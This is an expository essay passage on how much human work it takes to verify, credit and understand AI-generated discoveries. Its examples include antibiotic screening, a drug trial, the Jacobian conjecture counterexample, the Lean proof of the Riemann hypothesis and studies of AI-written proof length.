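Laboratory findings take more time and materials to check. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2023) looked for compounds that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium whose drug-resistant strains (MRSA) cause dangerous infections. They first tested thousands of compounds on the bacterium and on three types of human cell, then used the results to train networks that predict whether a compound will stop the bacterium growing and whether it will poison human cells.

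| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to train the networks | 39,312 |
| Of those, active against the bacterium | 512 |
| Scored by the networks | 12,076,365 |
| Predicted to be active and not toxic to human cells | 3,646 |
| Bought and tested in the laboratory after scoring | 283 |
| Leading candidates, both from one new class | 2 |

The team also looked for the part of a molecule that led the networks to score it as a likely antibiotic. They used a tree search, similar to the one in AlphaGo, to trim the molecule bit by bit until they found a small fragment that still scored highly. Molecules that share such a fragment may belong to one class. A chemist can read this explanation and test it by trying other molecules with the same fragment. Active compounds were more common among those in the predicted classes.

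The two leading candidates came from a class of compounds that worked against MRSA and another resistant bacterium. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, treatment reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold. This is good evidence that the class kills bacteria in a living animal, but it doesn't show that the compounds would be safe or effective in people.

The team did most of its laboratory tests before the networks made any predictions, testing about 140 times as many compounds to train the networks as to check the results. Scoring let the team consider about 300 times as many compounds as it had tested at the start, but it still needed experiments, and the later tests in mice are much slower than tests in a dish. The paper reports the number of compounds but not how many hours people spent on them.

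Checking is harder still when nobody knows what a discovery does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

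Anyone can look up the sequences and confirm that they exist. To find out what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them, put them in cells and test one possible function after another. A resemblance to CRISPR suggests where to start, but related enzymes often do different jobs. AlphaFold's predictions are easier to check because experimenters know from the predicted shape what to measure. Running more agents would probably produce more candidates like this one, and each would need its own experiments.

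### Why patients take longer than molecules

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the drug molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the company took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for the formal tests that come before human trials. The company reached that point in early 2021.

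*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) then reported a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The difference is encouraging, but these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

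A larger trial has to show whether the benefit is real and lasts. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the trial's first patient received the drug on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. By then, checking the drug would have taken about nine years, six times as long as finding it.

Paying for more hospitals would help the trial recruit patients sooner, but no one can tell whether the drug has slowed the scarring until the patients on the placebo get measurably worse. Trials for this disease usually follow each person for about a year. A better model could save money on failed trials by proposing a drug that is more likely to pass, but that drug would still need a trial.

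### Whether a result is new, and who deserves credit

A finding can be true without being new, and machines seem to be worse at judging novelty than at any of the other checks. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but it has no record of who first had the idea. To find out, someone has to recognise the same argument in an older paper, which may use different terms or solve a different problem.

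In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that its model Astra had produced using $2,000 of computing in total. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with 1,000 dimensions or more. Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but that the paper presented as original. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research.

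OpenAI had also said in its press release that no one had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. Another of the results, about groups, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, and blamed the publicity around it. OpenAI later corrected the press release.

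None of this makes the theorems false, but it changes what people can learn from them and how much the model appears to have discovered. A mathematician who wants to understand the new bound on packing balls, for example, would do well to start with Miller's paper. Specialists found the earlier sources within days by reading a paper of nearly 250 pages, but only because they knew the subject and, in Miller's case, because he had written one of the sources. OpenAI released more than 350 further findings on a single day in October, according to The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). At that rate, there may not be enough specialists to trace the history of each one.

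Developers can do some of this work before they publish. When Claude found a new result about the zeta function in August 2026, months before the full proof, two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined how it related to earlier research. Scientific American reported that the number theorist James Maynard praised the company for giving due credit. The check took two experts in the field, and Anthropic has not said how long they spent on it.

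Even a careful search of published papers can miss the source of a finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the CRISPR-like system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders would need the training data and the full record of the search to determine where the finding came from, and repeating the enzyme experiments would not help.

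## Working out why a machine-found proof is true

Mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true, and know who deserves the credit, without knowing why it is true. To find the reason, they have to rework the proof until its main ideas stand out from the routine steps. In 2026 this reworking took a few days for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but it is still unfinished for the Riemann hypothesis.

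### Five stages between an open problem and a textbook

In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao divides solving a problem into five stages. The first two are generating a proof and verifying it. The third is exposition, which means writing the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it. In the fourth, the community accepts the result as people digest it and use it in their own work. In the fifth, the result joins the standard theory that students learn, usually in a more general form and with a better proof.

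AI has made generating proofs much cheaper. Tao cites First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four systems gave an acceptable solution, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Lean has similarly made proofs easier to verify.

Tao expects AI to improve at exposition too, but AI-written proofs still tend to give too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors who struggle with a step leave traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers and filling their margins with frustrated notes.

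Tao argues that authors and their tools cannot speed up the last two stages by themselves, because those stages depend on what other people come to understand and value. Referees are volunteers, and a field needs long discussion to agree on the right form of a theory. He therefore expects proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them. This is already happening on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to check the argument.

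### A counterexample that anyone can check

In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) and return another point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant, which combines the map's nine partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches a tiny region around a point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, neighbouring points land in different places, so you can undo the map near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

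The counterexample is a map F with these three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, every term vanishes except the z in F₁. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, which gives

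F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point gives the same F₁, and every term in F₂ and F₃ changes sign, so they still add up to 0. The determinant takes longer by hand, but algebra software can calculate it at once. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it remains open in two.

Checking the formula doesn't explain where it came from or why it works. Three general polynomials of degree seven have 360 coefficients between them. Their determinant can have degree 18, so about 1,300 of its coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

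### Tao's explanation

Other mathematicians soon explained the example geometrically. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao rewrote their explanation with as little algebraic geometry as he could. It starts with a linear and a quadratic polynomial in two variables, s and t:

L = as + bt

Q = cs² + dst + et²

Multiplying them gives a cubic:

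LQ = ac·s³ + (ad + bc)·s²t + (ae + bd)·st² + be·t³

A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors. You can choose any one of them as L and multiply the other two to get Q, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. The counterexample needs this kind of overlap.

There is also a trivial overlap, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it by fixing the value of the resultant, a number that is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common:

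a²e − abd + b²c = 1

This condition also lets you undo the multiplication near any particular pair. L's root is different from both of Q's, so you can still tell it apart from them after a small change in the coefficients. If you know the product and roughly where L's root was, you can identify which of the product's three roots is L's, and then recover both polynomials.

L and Q have five coefficients, and the condition leaves four of them free. The resulting four-dimensional space is curved in a way that makes it unsuitable, so Tao adds a second condition, that the coefficient of s²t in the product is 1:

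ad + bc = 1

Three dimensions are left. To get a counterexample, Tao has to show that three ordinary coordinates can describe the allowed pairs, with only polynomials needed to convert pairs to coordinates and back.

Surprisingly, they can. If a is not 0, you can choose b and c freely, and the two conditions determine d and e. If a is 0, the conditions shrink to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, and you can choose d and e freely. Each value of a therefore leaves two free numbers. Apart from the scale of z, these are the coordinates with which Tao joins the two cases:

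a = x, b = 1 + xy, c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z

The formulas for d and e involve division by a, but the divisions cancel and leave polynomials. In these coordinates, F₁ is be, F₂ is 2(ae + bd) and F₃ is 2ac. The map just multiplies L by Q.

This also accounts for the three points. Their shared image, (−1/4, 0, 0), stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

L is t at the first point, s − t/2 at the second, and −(s + t/2) at the third. These are the three ways of choosing one factor. The determinant is constant because you can undo the map near every point. This means the determinant is never zero, and a polynomial that is never zero, even for complex numbers, must be constant.

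Conditions like ad + bc = 1 come in three types, and only one type produces a space that three ordinary coordinates can describe. Tao proves this step by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

The explanation appeared on 21 July, within days of the counterexample. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. Neither he nor the people whose geometric account he started from say how many hours they spent. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. Tao's account comes close to that. Someone who remembers the multiplication and the two conditions can rebuild the map with a page or two of algebra. They can also ask what would happen with polynomials of other degrees, which nobody would think to try from the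 formula alone.

This reconstruction took little work partly because the whole discovery fits in three lines and uses polynomials that students meet early in a mathematics degree. The hard part was recognising a familiar operation because it appeared in an unusual form.

### Proofs that people can read or rework

Occasionally an AI-generated proof needs almost no further work. Physics World describes one for an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability, but the language model used a different approach and produced a correct proof in less than a page.

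In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved a more famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitable grid give slightly more than n such pairs, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he expected the count to stay below n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1, once n is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed power above 1, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with more pairs than n raised to that power. Mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a commentary on it for other readers, but nobody seems to have recorded how long this took.

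Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two computer scientists, simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note. The proof concerns two problems. Given a list of n numbers, the 3SUM problem asks whether any three add up to zero, and simple methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two places in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n places. Researchers had long assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, the two scientists' paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP…*, reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

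The new methods are of little practical use. For a list of a million numbers, cutting the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent of the steps, and any extra overhead would cancel that. The main benefit is learning why the old barrier did not hold, so a clear proof matters more here than the algorithm. When experts strengthen a result, they give better evidence that they understand it than a summary would, because they have to understand it well enough to change it. This also makes exposition hard to separate from new research, since the experts were doing both at the same time.

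The invariant subspace problem has an even shorter solution. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with two or more dimensions and complex coordinates, every such operator maps some smaller space, such as a line through the origin, into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives an operator that doesn't. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

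A specialist can read five pages in an afternoon but may need much longer to understand them. The Jacobian counterexample was even shorter, but it seemed miraculous until people found the multiplication behind it. Mathematicians outside Anthropic have had the new paper for only days, so it is too early to tell how hard its construction will be to explain.

A proof's length also matters less if people already know its strategy. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three results that appeared on the same day by how well people understood them. The first shows that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down in finite time, and it came with a proof that people can read. The second shows the same for fluids with friction. Its paper still needs rewriting, but Tao could already describe the strategy,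 which is to compute an approximate solution that breaks down and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Experts had expected a proof might work this way. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

### Hundreds of results at once

OpenAI's October 2026 release was hard to digest because it was so large. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts counted 372 in 719 PDF files. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts writes that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, at minimum by saying which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty, splitting its work into too many papers, and leaving in errors serious enough for retraction.

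Huiberts holds machines to the same standard as human authors, who would have to revise the same papers before the ideas entered the accepted body of mathematics. Her argument is about who should do the work. In Olah and Carter's terms, a company that skips the explanation saves itself some work but creates more for each reader.

If each of the 377 results took a specialist two weeks to understand, one person would need more than 14 years to get through the whole release. Many specialists could share the work, but each result needs someone from the right field, and those people have their own research to do.

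Formal proofs don't reduce this work much. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett says he checked all the Lean proofs in the release with his own tools but did not understand any of them. One person could check the entire collection because the same tools work on every file.

When a proof comes from a single prompt, there is also no person who has spent a long time on the problem. Tao notes that authors help others understand a proof by describing their insights and false starts, and that current AI tools reveal little about how they reached an answer. Alpöge, by contrast, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for months. Tao considers it an advantage that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask.

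### How long is the Riemann proof?

Even the length of Alpöge's draft is in doubt. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge put it at more than 250,000 pages, then three days later called that figure a "joke" and changed it to 60,000. Alpöge also said he expected most of the draft to prove unnecessary. Nobody else can check either number because he hasn't published it.

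The size of the Lean code is certain, but it exaggerates how much there is to understand. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that volunteers found the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that were not yet in Mathlib. A number theorist may already know much of this from books.

Cleaning up the code automatically achieved little. The volunteers removed everything that the main theorem did not use, but this shortened the code by at most 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Rewriting the code worked far better. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two versions that they had rewritten with Claude. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. It compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary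 computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

The other version has about 300,000 lines, and Sernau's team wrote it for people to read, with documentation and a guide. The added explanation makes it four times as long as the compact one. Jay estimates that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages as ordinary mathematics, scaling down from the 250,000 pages that Alpöge first claimed. The same calculation gives about 310 pages if it starts from 60,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because each line of compact code contains more mathematics and so would need more explanation.

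### What people can explain so far

The clearest short account is an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the argument into 14 components, links 107 definitions and theorems to the Lean code, and summarises the proof in three steps.

The first step limits how far a suitable combination of weighted prime counts rises above its expected value. The excess at x stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like, throughout certain long stretches of numbers. Each stretch runs from some Y to Y^(3/2), so if Y were 10,000, the stretch would end at 1,000,000. Such stretches exist for arbitrarily large Y.

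The second step uses a link between primes and the zeros of the zeta function. A zero with real part β makes the excess swing by roughly x^β. If β were 0.6, the swings at x = 10¹² would be about 16 million, ignoring constants, while the first step limits the excess to little more than a million. The mismatch grows with x. The proof shows that any zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the excess past the limit in one of the stretches, so no such zero exists.

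The last step uses symmetry. Apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers, each zero with real part β has a partner with real part 1 − β. So if none of these zeros has real part above 1/2, none has real part below it, and all of them must have real part 1/2.

Most analytic number theorists would find the last two steps familiar, and the atlas calls them well understood. Computers have checked them separately, assuming the limit from the first step. The difficulty of the whole problem now lies in that limit. The atlas lists the theories and tools used to prove it but doesn't explain why combining them gives such a strong limit. The tools include chains of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and at x = 10¹² a chain would contain about a million of them. Naskręcki followed this part of the argument in the source code and checked only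 some of its pieces individually.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a more detailed working guide with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had 164 pages the day after the release and 265 a day later. It translates the argument into the language of classical number theory and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code guarantees the theorem, so these gaps are only in the guide's explanation.

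Other accounts followed within days. McBurnett lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Adriazola wrote his account with Claude and states which steps are taken on trust. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of all 175,187 files, uses software to guess each file's area of mathematics. Those guesses match a language model's classifications only about half the time, so the map is a rough guide.

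By 30 November the company Axiom had also extended the method to related hypotheses for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This is weaker evidence than usual that the people who extended the method understand it, because, as McBurnett notes, AI did much of the drafting and formalising in all of these projects.

This work went much faster than Tao's account of the later stages might suggest, though most of it was exposition. AI can evidently help produce a first draft of an explanation in a day, but a person still has to read 265 pages to find out whether the draft gives anybody a real grasp of the proof. Buzzard said in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. If he is right, understanding the proof will take hundreds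 of times as long as checking it, which took about a day.

### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *After Math* (2026), written after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say that a genuine proof has to be both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and build on. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore think that OpenAI had supplied an answer to the problem but not yet a solution.

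*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* applies this to the Riemann hypothesis and adds an argument about trust. A proof is special because a reader can in principle work through it and see that the theorem is true, without taking anyone's word for it. Nobody can do that by reading 17 million lines of Lean.

The argument about trust is weaker than the one about understanding. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can run a checker on the Riemann proof, and must then trust the software and hardware but not Alpöge or Anthropic. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that readers of ordinary proofs also rely on others, for results from fields outside their own expertise. A person who reads a 300-page argument may well have weaker grounds for believing it than someone who runs several independent checkers.

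The argument about understanding is stronger, and few people on the other side deny it. They reply that certainty is valuable even before understanding comes. De Toffoli and Duede agree that a formal proof "secures certainty" and call it an important contribution. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) similarly distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, meaning how well it serves the purposes proofs have in mathematics. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word "proof" means. The practical question is how valuable certainty is by itself.

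Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is very useful even if nobody can explain the proof, because mathematicians can now drop the condition from the many theorems they have proved that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Certainty also means that people trying to explain Alpöge's proof don't risk finding that it proves nothing, a risk that readers of Masullo's human-written draft did take. That draft was readable, but according to McBurnett, a project of about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Readers may still learn something from the draft.

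Tao is stricter than most about what mathematicians should publish. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even after formal verification. This rule is sensible for journals, whose referees have little time, but it would have been a bad reason to withhold the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, because Sernau, Rubinstein and Naskręcki all needed that code to begin explaining the proof.

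The more serious worry is that an early answer might stop people from working out why it is true. In a post on 3 September 2026, days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how to compute fluid flows well enough for their purposes, so a bare answer would change little for them. Mathematicians hoped that solving the problem would produce new methods. If most of the prestige goes to whoever gets the answer first, a young researcher may have little reason to spend two years finding a better argument.

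So far, this has not happened with the most famous problems. People explained the Jacobian counterexample within days, began on the Riemann proof within hours, and went on to publish new results about fluid equations in November. But those problems attract volunteers, and most of OpenAI's results from October are less famous. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for exposition and refereeing, and less for being first. McBurnett reports a similar argument from two people at MIT, Slava Gerovitch and Pavel Etingof, the latter of whom also consults part-time for Anthropic. Departments and prize committees would have to change what they reward, which is likely to take years. Huiberts demands that whoever announces a theorem also explain it. This would need no new prizes, and journals can already enforce it by sending a paper back.

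## Whether the cost rises as models become more capable

Mathematicians explained the Jacobian counterexample within days, but they may need years to explain the Riemann proof that came four months later. The difference may come from the problems rather than from the models becoming more capable, since Anthropic posted the invariant subspace paper, which is five pages long, only twelve days after the Riemann proof.

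### Three trends that can move in different directions

People who say that AI is outrunning human understanding may mean that each finding now takes more human work to understand. They may instead mean that this work is growing relative to the cost of producing findings, which is falling, or that the share of findings that nobody understands is growing.

Suppose a model proves a theorem for $2,000, and a specialist then spends 100 hours, worth $8,000, working out why it is true. A few years later, proving a theorem costs $100, and better tools have cut the specialist's time to 50 hours, worth $4,000. The cost of understanding a theorem has halved, but it has risen from 4 to 40 times the cost of proving it. If models also go from proving 10 theorems a month to 400, while specialists go from explaining 10 a month to 20, the share left unexplained rises from zero to 95 per cent.

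### Olah's prediction and large language models

According to Hubinger, Olah predicted in 2019 that how easily people can understand a network's concepts depends on how capable the network is. Very simple models are clear because they contain little. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to form full concepts and form muddled ones instead. Concepts become crisp and familiar near human level, then increasingly alien beyond it. If this is right, finding and stating what a model has learned should get easier for a while and then harder.

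Cammarata's readable image networks give some support for the middle of this curve. But a readable neuron is only one piece of a calculation, and following the whole calculation takes more work.

In 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to do that for a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Using a method called circuit tracing, they first trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of which features influenced one another and the answer, and tested it by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

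Anthropic said at the time that understanding one of these circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long as the successful ones, each explained prompt required about four times as much work.

In December 2026, with much stronger models to study, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team was having more success translating activations into text. Anthropic's production monitors already rely on tools that do this, though the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

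It's hard to say whether this fits Olah's curve. A language model can be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so it has no single place on the curve. A large model could also have mostly clear concepts and still take longer to explain because it has millions of them. And a network may look clearer in 2026 just because researchers have better tools for studying it.

Schut and colleagues ran the only direct test of whether people can learn concepts from a superhuman model, using AlphaZero. Four grandmasters learned to use some of its ideas, so people can learn at least some superhuman concepts. However, the researchers had already discarded any concept that a weaker network could not learn.

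### Why human mathematics is short

Proofs in Lean are easier to measure than concepts inside a network. To interpret the measurements, it helps to know why human proofs are as short as they are.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it stands out because it compresses well. Mathematicians name a definition or theorem, use the name in place of the full text, and build further names on it. A statement that is short as written (its wrapped length) becomes much longer when every name is replaced by what it stands for (its unwrapped length).

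Naming a few quantities can make numbers much shorter to write. Writing 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes if the only symbol is a stroke for 1, but 54 symbols if there are also symbols for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000. This works because the order of the strokes doesn't matter. Aksenov and colleagues compare this with strings in which order does matter, where even far more names save much less, because a typical string has few long pieces that recur.

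If they are right, people may have kept to this compressible region because they can't work outside it. A machine that can handle a million steps as easily as a hundred has no such limit. It could prove theorems that have no short proof, and people would then need more effort to reconstruct results as models became more capable, because no amount of rewriting could make those proofs short. So far, researchers have measured only whether AI-written proofs use names as well as human ones do.

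### What the Lean measurements found

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured 96 projects drawn at random from the 524 in OpenAI's public library, about as many as a laptop could handle. The human proofs used for comparison came from Mathlib and from two research efforts, one on Carleson's theorem and one on turning a sphere inside out. Aryal compiled all the proofs against the same version of Mathlib and counted the steps in the full proof that Lean checks, which can be much longer than the text an author types.

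Many proofs establish an intermediate claim and then use it. If the claim takes p steps to prove and the proof uses it u times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter when

(u − 1)·p > u + 1

The left side is the number of steps saved by naming a claim instead of repeating it, and the right side is the number of steps that naming it adds. Naming a 20-step claim that is used three times saves 40 steps and adds 4. Naming a claim that is used only once saves none and adds 2.

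Aryal also removed every intermediate claim, looked for pieces that now appeared more than once, and calculated how much shorter the proof would be if each piece worth naming had a name. The "saving achieved" below is the share of this reduction that the author's own claims could provide.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 |
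| Steps per theorem, in the median project | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Saving achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Saving achieved, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last row leaves out proofs that call automated tactics, which are commands that solve a routine step and write a long certificate into the proof. This comparison is fairer because authors can't reorganise the inside of a certificate, and in it the gap is smaller but remains. Automated tactics also account for most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs compared with Mathlib's.

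Naming repeated pieces can shorten these proofs only slightly, so the gap between 31 and 73 per cent is less important than it looks. Based on Aryal's averages, converted here to percentages, naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 8 per cent, whereas the existing claims shorten it by about 2 per cent. For Mathlib the figures are about 3 and 2 per cent. The measure also finds only exact repetition, so it misses the more valuable kind of lemma, a general statement that a mathematician applies to several different cases. A claim used only once can still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument, as most of Mathlib's intermediate claims do.

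A month later, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) looked at whole libraries in *Lean Census*, because a result is most useful when other proofs can build on it. They compared Mathlib with two smaller libraries with human-reviewed contributions and four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review. They left out projects aimed at a single theorem. An inline claim is a fact proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use it. A private result is one that no other file can use.

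| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text in results used exactly once | Private results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

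The median proof length ranged from 22 to 49 tokens (words or symbols) in the AI-written libraries and from 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. The human-written CSLib and the AI-written CSLib Frontier both cover computer science, and their medians were 12 and 34. But CSLib Frontier is much larger and has a different aim, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of AI authorship.

Mathlib keeps an archive of one-off proofs that people write and review but don't intend as a foundation for other work. These have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, so people evidently write this way too when they only want to prove one result. But the archive has few private results, so purpose doesn't explain why so much in the AI-written libraries is hidden from other files. Age and subject may also matter, since contributors have been tidying Mathlib for years and its subject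 areas differ by a factor of 17 in inline claims.

The largest gap comes from a December 2026 paper on "compression debt". A proof has a high debt if its author spelled out most of the argument in one place and put little of it into separate lemmas that others could reuse. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), a summary on an AI-written news site, the paper compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with all of Mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about 20 times longer.

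This is compatible with Aryal's finding that the typical theorem in OpenAI's library is no longer than the typical theorem in a human research project. Most theorems in a project are small supporting lemmas, which can be of ordinary length even when the proofs of the main results are very long.

The paper on compression debt also reports that both people and agents are less likely to build on a theorem with high debt. Among theorems of the same length, the agents choose ones with about as much debt as people do. The agents seem to share human preferences when they build on others' work, but not when they write their own.

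### Stronger models, careless writing or harder theorems

None of these studies compares a weaker model with a stronger one on the same theorems, so they don't show that proofs get longer as models improve. Capability is only one of at least three things that could make an AI-written proof long.

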